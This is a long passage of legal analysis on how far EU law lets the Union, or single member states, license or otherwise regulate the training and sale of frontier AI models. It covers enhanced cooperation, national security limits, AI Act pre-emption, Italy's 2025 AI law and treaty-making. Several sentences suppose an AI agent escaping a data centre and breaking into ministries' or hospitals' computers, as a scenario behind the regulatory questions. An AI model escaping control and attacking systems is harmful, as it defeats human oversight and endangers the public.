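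A training licence based on Article 352 TFEU, the reserve power, would always require unanimity. Article 48(7) TEU lets governments agree to switch from unanimity to majority voting in some areas, but Article 353 TFEU excludes Article 352 from that clause. Andrew Duff's *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) proposes deleting the exclusion and letting four fifths of the governments, representing two thirds of the population, make the switch. Both changes would need a treaty amendment.

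The general switching clause could cover Article 113, so the governments could in principle agree to decide a tax on training compute by majority vote. The Commission has other priorities for these clauses, and on 6 October 2026 it again recommended using them for sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions*.

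### Going ahead with nine states

The other way is enhanced cooperation, in which at least nine states adopt an EU law that binds only them. They may use it only as a last resort, when the EU as a whole cannot reach agreement within a reasonable time, and never in an area of exclusive competence. The Commission must propose the cooperation, the Parliament must consent, and the Council must authorise it in a vote of all 27 governments, normally by qualified majority. All 27 may then discuss the law itself, but only the participants vote on it. Other states can join later.

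States have used enhanced cooperation for divorce law and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, as Agence Europe notes. They have also used it to create a patent with the same effect in every participating state. Spain and Italy, which objected to the patent's language rules, told the Court that the other states were evading the unanimity requirement. The Court rejected their argument in 2013, holding that states may use enhanced cooperation even where the treaties require a unanimous vote.

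A €90 billion loan to Ukraine, the most recent large example, shows the limits of enhanced cooperation. On 19 December 2025 the member states' ambassadors concluded that the 27 states could not all agree within a reasonable time. The next day 24 states asked to proceed without Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia (Council of the EU, *Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine*, 2026). The Council adopted the loan regulation on 24 February 2026. But the EU budget could back the loan only if all 27 states agreed to amend the EU's long-term budget, and Hungary blocked that amendment (Vysotska and Protz, *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan*, 2026). Hungary lifted its veto on 22 April, and the Council adopted the last act the next day (Agence Europe, *EU loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027 firmly on track*).

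Enhanced cooperation would be most useful for a licence that only one government opposed. If Malta vetoed a training licence under Article 352, the other 26 could easily authorise a smaller group to proceed, although no court is known to have decided whether such a group may use that article. If a licence failed under Article 114 for lack of a qualified majority, the governments that had blocked it could also refuse the authorisation, unless they were willing to let others adopt a licence they did not want for themselves.

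### What a licence in nine states would do to the market

The treaties set no minimum population for the group of states in an enhanced cooperation. The nine smallest states have 4.4% of the EU's population and the nine largest have 79.3%, so the effect on developers would depend heavily on which states joined. Whichever states join, Article 326 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids enhanced cooperation to undermine the internal market, create a barrier to trade between member states or distort competition between them.

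A *sales* licence in nine states would probably break that rule. If Belgium took part and Austria did not, a developer could lawfully sell an unlicensed model in Vienna but would have to block customers in Brussels. Austrian companies that built software on the model could lose their Belgian market too. Article 114 exists to remove such obstacles, so it could hardly be the legal basis for a law that creates them. The law would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which sets common conditions for supplying models throughout the EU.

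Supporters could point out that the patent also has different effects inside and outside the participating states. But it gave inventors an extra option and did not shut anyone's products out of a national market.

A *training* licence would obstruct trade less, because a company could train a model in a state outside the group and sell it in all 27 member states. Opponents would instead object that the licence distorted competition by imposing a cost on developers and data centres inside the group that their rivals escaped. The participants could reply that they had burdened only themselves. Governments outside the group might be glad to authorise the licence, because companies would build new data centres in their countries instead.

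The main practical objection to a law that binds only some member states is that developers could move their riskiest training runs just across a border. If France took part and Spain did not, an AI agent that escaped from a Spanish data centre could reach French computers as easily as Spanish ones.

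## What does national security keep out of the EU's hands?

If an AI agent escaped from a Spanish data centre and broke into French ministries' computers, the French government would treat the attack as a matter of national security. The treaties leave national security to the member states, even where Article 114 TFEU would otherwise let the EU legislate by majority vote. The extent of this reservation matters for frontier AI because armies and intelligence services also deal with many of the dangers that prompt calls for regulation, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

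### What the treaties and the AI Act reserve

Under Article 4(2) TEU, the European Union must respect the essential functions of its member states, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article does not define national security, but in 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. Under this description, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten national security, but ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot would not.

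Article 346 TFEU gives each state two more specific rights:

- **Secret information.** A state may refuse to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security.
- **Arms.** A state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. The measures must not harm competition in products that are not meant for specifically military purposes.

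Article 346's exception for arms covers only products on a list the Council drew up in 1958, and the Court reads it narrowly. In *InsTiimi* (2012), the Finnish armed forces had bought a turntable for electromagnetic measurements without following the EU's tendering rules. The Court held that equipment with civilian uses qualifies only if it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A general-purpose AI model would fail that test, so France could not use the exception to exempt a developer's commercial models from the AI Act merely because the French army buys them. France could still refuse to tell the Commission what its intelligence services had learned from testing the models.

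Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company is responsible for them. Under Recital 24, a system meant for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, and so must a military system that police or civilian bodies later use for other work. The exclusion mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models.

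### Duties on private companies

British ministers used to order telecommunications companies to give the intelligence agencies their customers' traffic and location data in bulk. Privacy International, a campaign group, challenged the practice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government relied on the principle of conferral, according to the tribunal's account in an archive kept by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. The government argued that EU data law could not apply to the orders because the member states had never given the EU power over national security.

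The tribunal referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which heard it together with French and Belgian cases on the retention of communications data. Thirteen states intervened in support of the governments, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

On 6 October 2020, the CJEU rejected the governments' argument in *Privacy International* (C-623/17; *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2020). It held that the EU directive on privacy in electronic communications applies when a state requires a telecommunications company to pass data to an intelligence agency. The directive excludes state activities in the field of security, but EU Law Analysis (2020) explains that these are activities of the state and its authorities, unrelated to fields in which individuals are active. A company that must pass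 data to an agency is still handling its customers' data, which the directive regulates. The directive also lets states restrict privacy for national security under certain conditions, which would be pointless if every such restriction fell outside it.

The directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself without imposing any duty on a company. The judges distinguished the 2006 passenger-data rulings because the older data protection directive had excluded all processing for state security, whoever carried it out.

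In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided the same day, the Court applied the same approach to laws that made companies store everyone's traffic and location data. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring* (2020), EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention, whether to fight crime or to protect national security, except in response to a serious threat to national security. The threat must be genuine and present or foreseeable. An order to retain data must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

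That exception let France keep much of its retention system, subject to regular review. The French government had asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to disregard the ruling, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État refused, but it found that the terrorist threat justified general retention for the time being.

Both rulings depended on an EU law that already regulated the companies' conduct. A government that gives an order to an AI developer can therefore still argue that no EU rule covers the subject of the order, even if it cannot rely on national security alone.

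### Three cases for a frontier model

If a developer sells the same model to banks, hospitals and a defence ministry, the AI Act's duties apply to the developer in full, because it has placed the model on the market for general use. The Act does not cover the ministry's own use of the model for defence.

If the developer turns the same model into a tool for analysing intercepted messages and supplies it only to an intelligence service, Article 2(3) excludes the tool from the AI Act. The Act still covers the original model as long as it is on the market, so the developer must still assess its systemic risks and report serious incidents. If the police later use the tool to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to the tool as well.

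A developer that trains a model from scratch for an intelligence service probably does not have to report to the Commission's AI Office, because the state is exercising its own responsibility for national security through a contractor. Article 2(3) protects that responsibility regardless of who carries out the task. The question is harder for models than for systems because the specific exclusion covers only systems, so a literal reading might require the developer to report.

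If France required every developer to give a French security agency access to each new model a month before release, the order would impose a duty on private companies. Under *Privacy International*, its security purpose alone would therefore not take it outside EU law. A developer established in Ireland could argue that the order restricts its freedom to provide services in France. If the agency also received users' conversations, EU data protection law could apply. France would then have to show that the order was proportionate.

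The French government could reasonably reply, however, that the telecommunications directive closely regulated what companies did with their data, while the AI Act mostly does not cover models until they reach the market and has no rule on access for national intelligence services. The order would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if the agency could also block a release, because the order would then act as a national licence alongside the EU's common conditions for selling models.

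The EU could probably require that the AI Office get early access to models that are about to enter the market, so that it can check them. The passenger-data rulings suggest that the EU would struggle to base a law on Article 114 if that law gave national intelligence services access for their own purposes.

### Foreign suppliers and the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's institutions and governments are already arguing over this boundary in cybersecurity. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Cybersecurity Act with a law that would also restrict suppliers it considers risky because of their links to foreign governments. Many observers saw the Chinese equipment maker Huawei as the main target.

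As first proposed, the system would have worked in stages:

1. The Commission designates a non-EU country as a cybersecurity concern. Its criteria include laws that make companies report software flaws to the state and official support for hackers.
2. It lists suppliers with links to that country as high-risk, unless they can prove that the country has no undue influence over them.
3. Listed suppliers lose access to EU cybersecurity certificates, and mobile network operators must remove their components from key parts of the network within 36 months.

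Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Major Cybersecurity Package To Strengthen EU Cyber Resilience*.

The proposal cites only Article 114, and its Article 1(4) leaves national security to the member states. In *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, lawyers at the firm CMS call the Commission's market justification "extremely vague" and object that the proposal uses to close a market an article meant to open them. They argue that judging whether a foreign state is hostile is a foreign policy decision, which normally requires a unanimous vote by governments, and that the Commission would be making it through an ordinary market law.

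The Commission has better evidence of a market problem than it would have for an AI licence, because some member states already restrict Huawei equipment and others do not. It will have more difficulty showing that the law's main aim is to regulate the internal market rather than to conduct foreign policy. The binding duties fall on network operators and suppliers in the internal market, which helps its case, as it did in the data retention case that Ireland lost in 2009. But this law starts by judging foreign states, so it is easier to describe as foreign policy than a law that tells telephone companies which records to keep.

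Several governments shared these doubts. They asked the Council's lawyers to review the legal basis, according to a Council progress report of 22 May 2026 described in Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. The lawyers had not delivered their opinion by July, and none has become public since. Clubic's *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* reports that China also argued that the draft intruded on the member states' responsibility for national security.

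In late November the governments dropped the proposed power to designate countries. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026). The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *ΕΕ* (2026) that the Netherlands had already asked for possible retaliation to be taken into account. The revised text would still let regulators ban equipment from individual companies, and EU-wide risk assessments for each sector would consider the influence of foreign states.

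The change also makes Article 114 easier to defend as the legal basis, even if governments made it for commercial reasons. The Commission would be judging a supplier and its equipment, which is closer to product safety, and would no longer have to condemn a whole country. As of early December 2026, the Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on the law.

#### What the Court may decide first

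A pending case could affect how far national security limits EU law. Elisa Eesti, an Estonian telecommunications company, challenged its government's restrictions on the Huawei equipment in its network. On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice (CJEU) that a member state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security, but that EU telecommunications law still applies and the restriction must be proportionate (CJEU, *Advocate General Ćapeta*, 2026).

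According to Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026), she would require the state to show a "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious" risk by examining the equipment itself. A general suspicion based on the manufacturer's origin would not be enough. The state may also owe compensation if the burden on a company is disproportionately heavy.

Both sides in the dispute over the Cybersecurity Act can use her opinion. It confirms that EU law can govern equipment a state considers a security risk. But she also wrote that the EU has no competence to determine what is necessary to protect member states' security, which supports the governments that doubt the Commission's proposal.

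In September, Advocate General Biondi took a similar approach to Lithuanian rules that excluded two companies from public contracts for cars and railway equipment. The CJEU's *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité* (2026) reports that he would allow such exclusions if the authorities assess each case individually, give reasons and let the company go to court. No judgment in either case has come to light.

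### The foreign and security policy route

The EU has its own security powers under its common foreign and security policy. Under Article 24 TEU, this policy covers all areas of foreign policy and all questions relating to the EU's security, but national governments control it much more tightly than they control market law.

Decisions normally need unanimity, and the Parliament can only give its views. Article 31 TEU lets the Council use a qualified majority for some follow-up decisions, but a government can stop the vote by citing vital reasons of national policy.

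The Court of Justice generally has no jurisdiction over foreign policy, but it can review sanctions on named people and companies and decide whether a measure belongs under foreign policy. In 2024 it held that it can also hear claims about acts not directly related to political or strategic choices.

Article 24 also excludes legislative acts, so the Council could not use foreign policy to create a general licensing law for AI developers. It can adopt positions for international talks, send missions abroad and impose sanctions.

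The EU imposes economic sanctions in two steps. The Council first adopts a foreign policy decision unanimously. It then adopts a regulation under Article 215 TFEU by qualified majority, on a joint proposal from the EU's foreign policy chief and the Commission. The Council only has to inform the Parliament. The regulation binds companies throughout the EU.

The EU already has sanctions of this kind for cyberattacks from abroad. The Council of the EU amended them most recently in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/2546* of 16 November 2026. The Council can freeze the assets of those responsible and ban them from entering the EU. If a foreign government used AI agents to attack European hospitals, the Council could sanction the officials and companies behind the attack. It would be harder to sanction a developer whose agents had escaped by accident, because the Council would have to show that the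 developer was responsible for the attack or had supported it.

#### When would rules on AI move there?

Under Article 40 TEU, governments may not use foreign policy to bypass the procedures for market or trade law, and the EU may not use market or trade law to bypass the requirements of foreign policy. To decide which procedures apply, the Court uses its usual test of a measure's main aim and content, so a minister does not gain a veto over the AI Act just by calling frontier AI a security threat.

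The Court has sometimes accepted that this test leaves the Parliament with little say. In 2012 the Parliament argued that sanctions against people linked to al-Qaeda should be based on an article on terrorism that would have made it a co-legislator. The Court upheld the use of Article 215 because the sanctions' main purpose was to protect international peace and security.

A duty to test every model sold in the EU would still fall under Article 114, because it regulates all developers in the market alike. An order forbidding European cloud companies to train models for a particular hostile government would fall under Article 215. A general licence for exporting model weights would fall under the trade article.

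A ban on models from developers controlled by named foreign states would be the hardest measure to match to a legal basis. The Commission could defend it as a safety rule for the market if it assessed each developer and showed how state control made the model dangerous. If the law banned models from every developer in a listed country, opponents could argue that it was a sanction and needed the agreement of all 27 governments.

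## What can a member state still do alone?

If the EU's governments cannot agree on a licence for frontier models, one of them may want to introduce its own. Its parliament does not need a treaty article to do so, but it cannot legislate on matters that an EU internal market law already governs. Its freedom to regulate frontier AI therefore depends mainly on how much the AI Act governs.

### What the AI Act takes away

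Under Recital 1 of the AI Act, member states may not restrict the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises it. A recital only guides how courts read the articles, and this one does not mention models. Recital 97 distinguishes models from systems. A model is a component, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

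This omission makes little difference to the *sale* of models. Article 1 includes harmonised rules for placing general-purpose AI models on the market, and the Commission alone enforces them. If Austria required a further safety test before a developer could sell a model there, it would add to conditions that the EU has made uniform. An Austrian court would probably have to disapply the requirement.

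A state's power to regulate *training* is less clear. Article 1 lists no harmonised rules for training a model or using it inside a company, and Article 2(8) excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market. Under Protocol No 25 to the treaties, EU action in a shared field covers only the elements that the EU act governs. A state can therefore argue that it may still regulate the training of models that nobody will sell. A developer could answer that Recital 1 mentions "development", and that blocking a model also blocks every system built on it. That answer is strong if the developer plans to sell the model but weak if the model will stay in the laboratory. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

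### Does the Act displace more than it replaces?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned that the Commission's newly published proposal could pre-empt national rules. The draft imposed duties mainly on high-risk systems, but it harmonised the marketing of everything it defined as an AI system. EU product laws do not normally harmonise areas where they impose no requirements. A state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of a low-risk system would have needed the Commission's approval, even though the EU had no carbon rule of its own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described a "cliff edge" between systems with strict rules and systems with almost none.

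*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, makes a similar argument about the final Act. It says the Act occupies virtually all the policy space for AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this view, the Act removes far more national regulation, actual or potential, than it replaces. The article argues that preventing fragmentation is the Act's main purpose and that people debating the Act's future should acknowledge this, but it does not oppose harmonisation.

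There is a good case for uniform rules. Without them, a company selling software in all 27 member states would have to follow 27 sets of requirements, which a small company can afford less easily than Google can. Legislators may also leave a product free of special duties because they have decided it does not need them, and a state that added its own would undermine that decision. But legislators cannot foresee every use of AI, and a state that discovers a new harm may have to wait years for the EU to amend the Act.

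The final Act also leaves member states more room than the draft did. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that the draft might force France to disapply its rules on public bodies' use of algorithms, but Article 50(6) now preserves national transparency duties for organisations that use AI systems. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, cites the view that the Act's harmonisation is not strictly "maximum", because it leaves several areas where states can act. In *Philip Morris*, the Court let states add packaging rules because the tobacco directive harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging. The AI Act has no such general limit, so a state would have to rely on the Act's individual exceptions.

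The complaint is weaker for frontier models on sale, since the EU does impose duties on their developers. The Act imposes few duties, if any, for models that developers don't release, but it also leaves member states the most freedom to regulate them.

### Exceptions in the Act itself

Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI systems. Since 2021, for example, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives about the algorithms that affect working conditions. A state could go further and require employers to get the representatives' consent before using an AI system to allocate shifts.

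States may also set stricter limits on remote biometric identification than the Act does. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. If an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, a national authority can generally order its withdrawal, but the Commission reviews the order if another state objects.

These exceptions concern what people do with AI systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has no similar exceptions, so a state that wants stricter duties for the developer of a model on sale has to rely on the treaty.

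### Asking the Commission for permission

Article 114 TFEU lets states depart from harmonised rules in a few situations.

| Paragraph | What a state may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 114(4) | Keep a stricter law that it already had | A major need, such as public security, health or the environment |
| 114(5) | Introduce a stricter law | New scientific evidence on the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU acted |
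| 114(8) | Report a public health problem | The Commission must examine whether to propose EU measures |
| 114(10) | Take provisional measures | The EU law contains a safeguard clause allowing them |

Under paragraphs 4 and 5, the state must notify the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the law. The Commission may take up to six months more if the case is complex and human health is not in danger. If it does not decide in time, the law counts as approved. The Commission must check that the law is not a means of arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. After approving a law, it must consider whether to adapt the EU rules (paragraph 7). If a state misuses these powers, the Commission or another state can take that state directly to the Court (paragraph 9).

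A member state can keep an old law more easily than it can introduce a new one. In *Denmark v Commission* (C-3/00, 2003), the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to let Denmark keep stricter limits on nitrites, which are preservatives used in meat. Denmark could rely on its own assessment of the risk and did not need new scientific evidence.

Upper Austria, one of Austria's nine federal provinces, drafted a three-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, although an EU directive already governed their release. The ban was meant to protect organic farming and biodiversity. Austria notified the draft to the Commission in March 2003 and relied on a study of the risks to organic and conventional farms. The European Food Safety Authority found no new evidence in the study, and nothing to show that Upper Austria's ecosystems were unusual enough to need a separate risk assessment. The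 Commission rejected the ban that September.

Austria and the province lost in the EU's lower court and again in the Court of Justice on 13 September 2007 (C-439/05 P). They complained that the Commission had not heard them before deciding, but the judges held that a state has no right to be heard in this procedure, because it sets out its case when it notifies the law. On the substance, a state must prove both the new evidence and the specific problem, and Austria had not done so.

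A state would find these conditions even harder to meet for frontier AI. No member state is known to have had a licensing requirement for AI models that it could keep when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Public security is not an accepted ground for a new law, so fear of cyberattacks would not be enough. A state worried about AI-designed pathogens could only ask the Commission to consider proposing EU measures. The danger would also have to be specific to the state passing the law, whereas an AI agent that escapes from a data centre threatens every country with an internet connection.

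In 2015 the EU changed its legislation to let member states restrict the growing of genetically modified crops, a power Austria had sought and then used. The EU could likewise amend the AI Act to let member states license the training of AI models, without letting them keep out models approved elsewhere.

### Subjects outside the Act

Member states keep wide powers over subjects that the AI Act does not regulate, and some of these give them considerable influence over developers.

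A member state can use its criminal law to prosecute a manager whose recklessness causes a death, including through an AI system. It can also create new offences, as Italy has done for harmful deepfakes. But it cannot use a prison sentence to enforce a condition that EU law forbids it to impose. For example, if EU law prevented France from requiring a licence to sell a model, France could not make unlicensed sales a crime.

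**Liability.** From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules cover software. They let individuals claim compensation when a defective product causes injury, property damage or data loss, and states may not make these rules stricter or more lenient. The rules largely exclude business losses. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the Court let France extend the previous directive's rules to damage to business property, which that directive did not cover. A state could likewise make a developer compensate companies for damage caused by its escaped AI agents, even if the developer was not at fault. The state could apply this rule to damage on its own territory from a model trained in Texas, which a national training licence could not reach.

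**Tax.** France has taxed the revenue of large digital companies at 3% since 2019, and a state could tax the computing power used for training. In 2020 the Court accepted Hungarian turnover taxes that fell mainly on foreign-owned companies, because the rates depended on turnover, not nationality. A tax high enough to stop training could be challenged as a ban in effect.

**Procurement.** A ministry can make access to safety test results a condition of buying a model. The condition applies only to developers that choose to bid, and it must relate to the purchase and treat bidders equally.

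**Land and electricity.** In February 2022 the Dutch government suspended permits for very large data centres for nine months, and later confined most such projects to two areas in the north. EU law limits planning decisions like these less than it limits national product rules, though the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could harmonise some permits. A planning authority can refuse a building because the grid is full, which prevents any training there. If it approved the building on condition that nobody used more than 10^25 operations to train a model there, it would be regulating AI, and a developer could challenge the condition on the same grounds as it could challenge a national licence.

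### Notifying the draft, and the home-country rule

A state that has kept its powers may still have to show the Commission a draft law before adopting it. Directive 2015/1535 requires states to notify draft technical regulations, which include rules aimed specifically at online services and many product requirements. The state must then wait three months before adopting the draft. If the Commission or another state issues a detailed opinion that the draft would obstruct the internal market, the wait becomes four months in total for rules on online services and six for most product rules. It becomes a year if the draft concerns a matter covered by a pending EU proposal. A state need not wait if it is responding to an urgent and unforeseeable threat.

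The European Commission received an Italian draft on online age checks on 16 October 2024 and issued a detailed opinion on 15 January 2025, one day before the three-month period ended. Italy answered in February, and the Commission acknowledged the adopted text on 21 October. A detailed opinion warns the state that the Commission may sue, but it does not veto the law. Failure to notify has a stricter consequence, because since *CIA Security* (1996) national courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the state should have notified and did not.

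The home-country rule comes from the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. An online service must follow the rules of the member state where its provider is established, and other states may not generally restrict it for reasons within the field the directive coordinates. They can make exceptions for reasons such as public security, but only to restrict a "given" service. Except in urgent cases, they must first ask the home state to act and must notify the Commission.

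Austria tested this exception with a 2021 law that required large platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for handling complaints about illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European companies are in Ireland, argued that Austria could not impose it on them. The Court agreed in *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), decided on 9 November 2023. It held that a general law covering a whole category of services does not target a "given" service. If every state could pass such laws, it reasoned, providers would face different rules in each country, which the directive was meant to prevent.

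A chatbot that customers pay to use online is probably an "information society service" under the E-Commerce Directive, whose home-country rule generally leaves regulation to the member state where the provider is established. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries. Austria, for example, could act against a particular dangerous chatbot supplied from Ireland, but could not impose general safety rules on all chatbots supplied from there. Ireland could impose rules on the companies based there, within the limits of the AI Act. However, the directive forbids any member state to require permission merely for running an online service. A provider with no establishment in the EU cannot rely on the home-country rule.

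### Italy's law of 2025

Italy became the first member state with a broad AI law of its own when Law 132 entered into force on 10 October 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Italy's AI Law*). The government had presented the bill in spring 2024, before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. Italy notified the bill to the Commission on 2 August 2024 and received a detailed opinion in early November (Agrati 2025, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*).

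The notification was confidential, and accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli, relying on a parliamentary record, identifies objections to only two articles, on labelling AI-generated content and on favouring Italian data centres. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* describes a much longer list, including Italy's own definition of AI models, its limits on professionals' use of low-risk systems and the independence of its supervisors. The Italian parliament changed several of these provisions:

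| Subject | Original bill | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated broadcasts and video | A visible "IA" mark at the start and end | Deleted |
| Public purchasing | Favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres | Buyers *may* favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data there |
| AI models | Italy's own definition, broader than the EU's | The AI Act's definition |
| Patients | Told about the use of AI, its benefits and how it reaches decisions | Told about the use of AI |

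The labelling rule showed that a national law can conflict with the Act even when both have the same aim. The Act requires AI-generated content to be detectable, but it does not require the two-letter on-screen mark that the rule prescribed. A broadcaster working in several countries might have needed a different mark in each. Agrati adds that states may not even copy a directly applicable EU regulation into national law, because people could then mistake its rules for national ones.

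The most important provision for developers in the final text of Italy's AI law is Article 3(5), which rules out duties beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). A company that trains a frontier model in Milan therefore has no additional safety duties under the Italian law.

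The law's additions mostly affect other people. Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading a deceptive deepfake faces one to five years in prison. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, though Hogan Lovells reads this as covering only consent to the use of their personal data. The bill also changed the offences of market rigging, market manipulation and plagiarism, according to a dossier by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house. The government had until October 2026 to adopt more detailed rules by decree, including on the data and methods used to train AI. Those decrees would have to respect the same limits.

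Agrati thinks that even an optional preference for Italian data centres encourages buyers to discriminate, and that the Commission could still bring infringement proceedings, though it is not known to have done so. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, the Commission wanted supervisors as independent as the data protection authority. Italy nevertheless chose two government agencies, a choice that Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) also criticises.

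Italy's experience shows that the Commission will press a state to remove even fairly small additions to the Act. The Italian parliament withdrew or softened the provisions before any court could examine them, so the case leaves open how far a state can go.

### Could France license training runs?

Suppose France required a licence for every training run on its territory that used more than 10^25 operations. A French agency would check the developer's security and testing plans, and could refuse the licence. The requirement would apply equally to French and foreign companies.

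France would have a weak case under the AI Act for licensing the development of a model that the developer intends to sell. The developer's duties already cover systemic risks that arise during development. If the French agency refused a licence over the same risks, it would block a product that the EU might have accepted. France could argue that it regulates only conduct in French data centres and would admit models trained elsewhere. That would help, but a court would probably still find that the licence interfered with the Act's common rules.

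France would have a much better case for regulating a model that a company or university will use only for research. In a January 2024 opinion on Airbnb, which Burelli quotes, Advocate General Szpunar reasoned that an EU regulation does not prevent a member state from applying a national law that falls outside the regulation's scope. Burelli doubts that this reasoning helps a state regulate a sector that the Act covers only in general terms, but Article 2 of the Act expressly excludes pure research. The treaty also leaves states free to regulate research even after the EU has acted.

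If the AI Act did prohibit the licence, the derogations in Article 114 would not permit it. France had no existing licensing law to keep, and fear of cyberattacks or loss of control is not a ground for introducing one. A national security purpose would not be enough either, because the licence would bind private companies.

France should notify the Commission of its draft licensing law and wait a few months before adopting it. It could argue that it doesn't have to, because a permit for an activity is not a technical regulation. The Court has excluded some rules that merely require companies to obtain authorisation for their business. But if France skipped notification and was wrong, its courts could not enforce the licence against anyone, which would be much worse than a short delay.

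**The home-country rule.** Training a model is not in itself an online service, so the E-Commerce Directive would not normally protect a developer that trains one for its own use. Renting out computing power is an online service. If an Irish company rented out servers near Paris, Ireland would still be its home state, because under the directive that depends on where a company runs its business, not where its computers are. France should therefore require the licence from the developer, not the cloud company.

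**Free movement.** A Spanish developer that wanted to open a laboratory in Lyon could argue that the licence restricted its freedom of establishment. France could justify the restriction on public safety grounds if the rule was proportionate and the agency applied objective criteria that developers could know in advance. It would need evidence that large training runs are dangerous, and the Hugging Face incident would help. The developer would reply that the licence protects nobody if companies can train the same model in Spain. A French company training a model only for its own use might be unable to challenge the licence on this ground, since free movement rules do not normally apply to situations confined to one country.

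France could probably defend a licence requirement for models that stay in the laboratory, but companies could easily avoid it. A company could say that it planned to sell its model, start training without French permission, and later decide to keep the model to itself. France could ask for evidence of those plans, but developers often do not know whether a model will be good enough to sell until they have trained it.

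France could more easily defend a rule that required developers to tell its agency about each large training run but gave the agency no power to refuse permission. Such a rule would restrict developers much less and would not stop any model from reaching the market, although France would still have to explain why it needed information that the Commission already receives about many of the same models.

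## Who can commit Europe to an international agreement on frontier AI?

A French or EU licence could not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, but a treaty between Europe, the United States and other countries could. Who would have to sign the treaty for Europe depends mainly on how much of its subject EU law already covers.

### When only the EU may sign

The Court of Justice laid down the basic rule in 1971 in *ERTA* (22/70), a case named after a European agreement on how long lorry drivers may work and must rest. The European Community had adopted a regulation on the same subject in 1969. In 1970 the Council agreed that the member states would finish negotiating the agreement themselves, and the Commission sued.

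The Court held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may not take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules, whether they act separately or together. Otherwise a government could promise a foreign partner something that its own courts would have to disregard. The Commission still lost the case, because the negotiations had begun years before the regulation was adopted and a late change of negotiator could have made them fail.

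Article 3(2) TFEU now gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement if an EU legislative act provides for the agreement, if the EU needs it to exercise an internal power, or if it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The last ground matters most for AI.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that an international agreement can affect EU rules if it falls within an area they already largely cover, even if it doesn't contradict them and covers some matters they do not (C-114/12). The case concerned a convention on broadcasters' rights planned by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The EU governments wanted to negotiate parts of the convention themselves, arguing that EU copyright law did not cover everything it might contain, such as the protection of signals before broadcast. The Court annulled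 their decision to share the negotiations with the Commission.

Member state governments have reason to dislike this test, since each EU law they accept can reduce their power to make their own international agreements. The test is also vague, because the Court has never specified how much overlap is enough. But it gives foreign partners a single counterpart that can carry out what it promises.

### Agreements that every member state must ratify

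If part of an agreement falls outside the EU's exclusive competence, the EU and its member states often conclude it together as a mixed agreement. Each state must ratify a mixed agreement under its own constitution.

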